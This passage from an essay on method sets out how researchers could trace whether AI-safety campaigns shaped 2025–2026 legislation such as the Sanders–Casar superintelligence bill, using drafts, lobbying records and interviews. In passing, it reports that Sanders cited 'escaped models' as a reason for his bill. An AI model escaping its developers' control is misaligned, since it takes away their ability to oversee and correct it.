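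The outcomes number perhaps a dozen, and they influenced one another. Nearly everything after July 2026 also followed the Hugging Face break-in, which could have led to the same speeches and bills without any campaign. Counting wins for each approach would therefore show little about which worked better. Researchers would do better to follow a few decisions closely and look for evidence that fits only one explanation.

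Drafts are the best place to start looking for a campaign's influence. If a clause first appears in a union's letter and later in a bill in the same words, the union probably had some influence, especially if nobody else had asked for it. Removed clauses can also be evidence of influence. New York's ban on risky releases disappeared between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, and the correspondence from those months could show who objected to it. Influence is unusually easy to trace in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the September call among the efforts it builds on, but not the superintelligence statement or the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

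The Sanders–Casar bill offers another test. According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary covered AI that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range" of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which is a higher bar. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September. He spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly on the 15th, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and introduced the bill on the 23rd. The assembly came too late to explain the announcement. If the definition changed between the announcement and the introduction, and not just in the reporting, his staff could say who suggested the change.

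Lobbying records show which organisations worked on a bill, when, and how much they spent on lobbying in that period. They usually don't show which side an organisation took or what its lobbyists told a senator, so researchers also need letters, calendars and interviews. Records of calls from voters would be especially useful for studying the moratorium. If most callers to Blackburn's office on 30 June 2025 mentioned children, that would support a different explanation than if most mentioned Bannon's show.

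Politicians' stated reasons are easy to find but hard to trust, as Newsom's veto message illustrates. They are more convincing when a politician gives them before the pressure begins, or when they are awkward to admit. Sanders' office justified his bill by citing the escaped models and the companies' promises to pause if their technology became unsafe. These reasons are believable, but they also suit a senator who has spent decades criticising large companies. They don't show whether any campaigner helped persuade him.

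To show that a demand for a pause helped a milder law, researchers would need evidence that a legislator changed position because of the demand. A memo advising a senator to back audits to head off the Sanders bill would be strong evidence. So would a company dropping its opposition to audits soon after a pause bill gained sponsors, provided the break-in had not already changed its mind. Evidence of the opposite effect could include a member withdrawing from an audit bill and blaming its association with people who wanted a halt. Congress will probably take up both the FRONTIER Act and a new version of the Sanders bill in 2027. Researchers could record members' positions on audits before then and interview their staff as those positions change, while people still remember the reasons.
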